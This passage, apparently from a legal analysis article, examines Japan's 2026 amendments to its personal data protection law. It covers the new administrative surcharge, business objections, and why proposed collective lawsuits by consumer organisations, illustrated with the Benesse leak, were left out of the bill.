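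The package argument is convincing for statistical creation. Patients whose hospital shares their records under the new exception can't refuse, and depend on the recipient to respect the limits. Removing the consent requirement therefore creates a new need for enforcement. The argument is weaker for a surcharge on list brokers, whose sales were already illegal, but the PPC's point about illegal gains applies to them.

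The Act makes breaches of the statistical creation rules subject to the surcharge, but the payment condition also applies to them. A recipient that sells the records would owe a surcharge if the other conditions were met, but one that secretly uses them to choose its own customers might not, unless the resulting sales count as payment for the violation.

### What companies still don't know

A Cabinet Order will set the method for calculating the surcharge. A&O Shearman expects PPC guidelines to clarify what reasonable care means, and notes that failing to maintain an adequate compliance system may count against a company. The study group's examples of sufficient care were extreme. In one, an impostor skilfully deceived a company that checked identities properly. In another, a contractor forged the consent forms.

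The Japan Association of New Economy, which had signed the joint opinion with Keidanren, responded to the bill in April 2026. In *Statement from JANE Representative Director Mickey Mikitani Regarding the Cabinet Decision*, Mikitani (2026) acknowledged that the government had made some changes in response to comments, but still feared an excessive chilling effect. He asked for clarity about the conditions on care and harm, but did not call for the surcharge to be dropped. He described the harm condition as an infringement of a person's rights or interests or a specific risk of one. This is the study group's wording, and such harm would be easier for the PPC to prove than the "significant" harm in A&O Shearman's summary.

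Mikitani also asked the PPC to be more open about its enforcement policy, since it had issued few recommendations and orders and had used vague words such as "malicious" throughout the review. The joint opinion had cited the lack of orders as a sign that companies comply. With so few orders, companies also have little evidence of what the PPC will penalise.

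## Lawsuits by consumer organisations

A surcharge goes to the state, so it does not compensate the people whose data a company misused. To give them more ways to obtain a remedy, the PPC also considered letting consumer organisations sue under the APPI. One proposal would let approved organisations seek injunctions to stop a company's unlawful practices. The other would let organisations with a further approval recover damages for many victims at once. Keidanren opposed both, and the 2026 amending Act contains neither.

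### How the two procedures work in consumer law

Japan already has both procedures for consumer disputes. The prime minister approves the organisations that can seek injunctions. Wakai, Naka and Kawakami explain that the Consumer Contract Act lets these organisations act against improper sales methods and unfair contract terms. The organisation first sends the company a written demand, and can sue a week later if the company has not complied. It does not seek money, and no individual victim needs to take part because the organisation has its own right to sue.

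Damages recovery has been available since 2016 and has two stages. The organisation first asks a court to declare that the company owes money to a group of consumers for a common reason. If it wins, consumers can authorise the organisation to claim for them, and the second stage settles how much each receives. In the first judgment under this procedure, in March 2020, the Tokyo District Court held that Tokyo Medical University had to refund exam fees to applicants after secretly marking down women and people who had applied before. The court would not rule on travel and hotel costs for the group as a whole because they differed between applicants.

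Neither procedure works like an American class action, although Digital Watch's *Japan approves APPI amendment bill on personal data, AI training, and fines* calls the PPC's plans "consumer class actions".

| | Injunction in Japan | Damages recovery in Japan | US class action for damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sues | An approved consumer organisation | A specially approved consumer organisation | One or more victims, if the court lets them represent the rest |
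| Who takes part | No individual has to | Consumers who join after the court has found the company liable | Everyone in the class who does not opt out |
| Result | The company must stop the practice | Compensation for those who joined | Compensation for the whole class, and sometimes punitive damages |

American class-action lawyers often take a share of the award, which gives them a strong reason to look for cases. The Japanese organisations are non-profit bodies under government supervision.

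### What the proposals would have added

The study group that met in 2024 considered injunctions against violations that already entitle a person to demand that a company stop using their own data. Watanabe, Koshida and colleagues list the three examples in its report:

- A company passes many customers' data to others without obtaining their consent properly.
- A company displays people's data on a website although this exposes them to discrimination.
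- A company acquires data that it knows, or could easily find out, another firm's employee took illegally.

At present each person has to make their own demand, and many will not know they have a reason to. Poor security is not among the violations that allow such a demand, so this kind of injunction would not have forced a company to improve its security.

The proposal on damages was about distress. Since October 2023, an organisation has been able to claim for distress as well as financial loss if the main facts that determine the amount are common to a large number of consumers. The claim must also either accompany one for property loss with the same cause or be for distress that the company caused intentionally.

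When a company carelessly leaks its customers' names and addresses, a claim for distress usually fails the second condition, because the company did not intend the leak and the customers lost no money. The study group concluded in its report that most claims for distress over leaks fall outside the procedure for this reason. But if thieves use leaked card numbers to buy goods, the victims have a property loss, and an organisation may be able to claim for their distress as well.

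The procedure is also limited to claims connected with a consumer contract, so people can't normally use it against a list broker that trades their details.

### Example: the Benesse leak

In 2014 the education company Benesse discovered that a contractor's worker had copied its customer database and sold the data to list brokers. One parent sued for ¥100,000 in damages. The Supreme Court sent the case back to the Osaka High Court, which awarded him ¥1,000 in November 2019.

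The basic court fee for a claim of that size was also ¥1,000, and that covered only the first court. A lawyer who spent ten hours on such a case at ¥20,000 an hour would have charged ¥200,000, or 200 times the award. A winning plaintiff recovers little of this, since Japanese courts usually add only about a tenth of the damages for lawyers' fees.

Benesse estimated that the leak involved about 28.95 million customer records, excluding duplicates. At ¥1,000 per record, the total harm comes to about ¥29 billion. Courts valued the leak differently, and in one case the Tokyo High Court awarded ¥3,300 per person, which would bring the total to more than ¥95 billion. Either total is very large, but hardly anyone has a financial reason to sue over their own share.

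A collective case spreads the cost across many claimants. Suppose an organisation spends ¥30 million to prove that the company is liable, plus ¥400 per person to contact people and check their claims, and can recover these costs from the awards. Each ¥1,000 award then leaves ¥600 towards the ¥30 million, so the case breaks even with 50,000 people, fewer than 0.2% of the records. The victims would receive money only if more people than that joined. If handling each claim cost more than ¥1,000, the case would lose money however many people joined. Damages recovery might therefore have worked for large leaks with cheap online claims, but not for small ones.

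### Keidanren's objection

In the joint opinion of April 2024, Keidanren and the seven other groups strongly opposed collective lawsuits, arguing that these, like surcharges, could discourage the use of personal data. They did not distinguish between injunctions and damages, and gave no argument that applied only to lawsuits.

An injunction does not require a company to pay damages. If the court decides correctly, the company only has to stop a practice that was already illegal. A company might still drop a lawful use of data to avoid a dispute, especially where the rules are unclear, but it has much less to fear from an injunction than from a claim for compensation.

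The objection is stronger for damages. A claim for ¥29 billion could ruin many companies, and a company might decide not to collect data that could one day leak. But the liability would come from poor security rather than use of the data, so a company could also reduce it by protecting the data better. The liability would be lower still because people would have to join the claim. If people joined for 1% of the Benesse records, the company would owe about ¥290 million.

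The joint opinion's other point was that the PPC had hardly ever issued an order. This can support the opposite conclusion, because there is more reason to let others sue if the regulator rarely acts.

Keidanren did not develop its objection in its own opinion of April 2025, which left the lawsuits for separate discussion.

### Other business arguments and the replies

The Japan Association of New Economy made a fuller case in April 2025. The PPC's digest of comments repeats its argument almost word for word without naming the association, so a reader could easily mistake it for Keidanren's. The digest does not name the supporters of collective lawsuits either, so readers cannot tell which comments came from consumer groups and which from the bar federation.

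The association argued that outsiders can often recognise improper sales methods, misleading advertisements and unfair contract terms, but that determining whether a company is handling data illegally takes detailed investigation and expertise. Supporters of injunctions replied that consumer organisations were needed where the PPC's enforcement did not reach. They wanted to limit injunctions to violations likely to harm people's rights.

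Some violations are easier to see than others. Anyone can read a privacy policy or find a website that maps bankrupt people, but an outsider is unlikely to notice a company buying a stolen list. This is a good reason to limit injunctions to practices that organisations can observe or document. It is a weaker reason to reject injunctions altogether, since consumer law already lets organisations act against sales calls that they have to reconstruct from complaints.

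The association also feared that consumer organisations would mistakenly send demands to companies that had nothing to do with an incident. None of the supporters whose comments appear in the digest answered this directly. The existing system offers some protection, because the government can withdraw an organisation's approval and a company does not have to obey a demand unless a court agrees with it. A wrongly accused company may still have to investigate its own systems to respond. Consumer organisations have been able to send such demands since 2007, but the association cited no case of a demand sent to the wrong company, so it is hard to tell how serious the problem would be.

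On damages, the association pointed out that organisations could already claim for distress except where a leak resulted from carelessness and caused no financial loss. It wanted to see how this recent change worked before going further. Supporters answered that in leak cases each victim loses very little, can't realistically sue, and would struggle to prove the company's fault, so most give up.

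The supporters have the stronger argument. Experience with the new rules could show what collective distress claims cost companies and whether organisations bring them responsibly, but not how to help the victims of careless leaks, because the rules exclude them. Some supporters also considered both kinds of lawsuit essential if companies were to use more data without consent.

### Why the PPC left both proposals out

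The PPC had recommended both procedures in March 2025 but left them out of the bill in its policy of January 2026. It cited the state of cooperation between the parties concerned, and said it still had to work out how a system of lawsuits by consumer organisations fits with the APPI, whose purpose is to protect the rights and interests of individuals.

The policy does not explain the second reason further, but the difficulty is that the approved organisations exist to protect consumers, while the APPI protects employees, job applicants and people on a broker's list as well as customers. Lawmakers would have to decide whether such an organisation could also sue for students whose data a job-search service sold to employers.

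Neither reason is Keidanren's argument that lawsuits would discourage the use of data. The first partly reflects business opposition, because consumer and business groups were unlikely to cooperate on a procedure that business groups rejected. Digital Watch also reports that business and technology groups opposed the PPC's earlier plans. But the same groups strongly opposed the surcharge, and the PPC kept a version of it.

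The surcharge probably fared better than the lawsuits partly because it was better prepared. According to Watanabe, Koshida and colleagues, the surcharge took up most of the study group's time, the secretariat never finished explaining the lawsuits, and the group's report contained no detailed design for them. After the report came out, these lawyers put the chance of becoming law at about 10% for the lawsuits and 100% for the surcharge. In June 2025, the Cabinet's plans for the bill included surcharges, orders and penalties as possible means of enforcement, but not collective lawsuits.

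Instead of the lawsuits, the PPC wants better communication between companies and the people whose data they hold. It hopes consumer organisations will collect people's concerns, and it plans to improve its telephone advice line and use what it learns there to work more closely with those involved. This may bring more violations to the PPC's attention, but it neither compensates anyone nor gives an organisation the power to stop a violation. The surcharge does not cover leaks either, so a company that carelessly leaks data without causing financial loss faces neither a surcharge nor a collective claim for distress.

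### The Diet's request

Watanabe reports that the government repeated in the Diet that it was postponing both procedures while it worked out how they would fit with the existing consumer system. In their supplementary resolutions, the committees of both houses asked the government to continue studying the procedures with a view to introducing them, and to pay full attention to the opinions of consumers and businesses. This goes further than a request for neutral study, though the resolutions set no deadline.

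The lower house's committee asked for remedies for harm from the "unlawful" handling of personal information, while the upper house's committee left out the word "unlawful". Read literally, the upper house version could include harm from lawful handling, but Watanabe treats the two requests as essentially the same. He expects collective lawsuits to be one of the main issues in the next review of the APPI.
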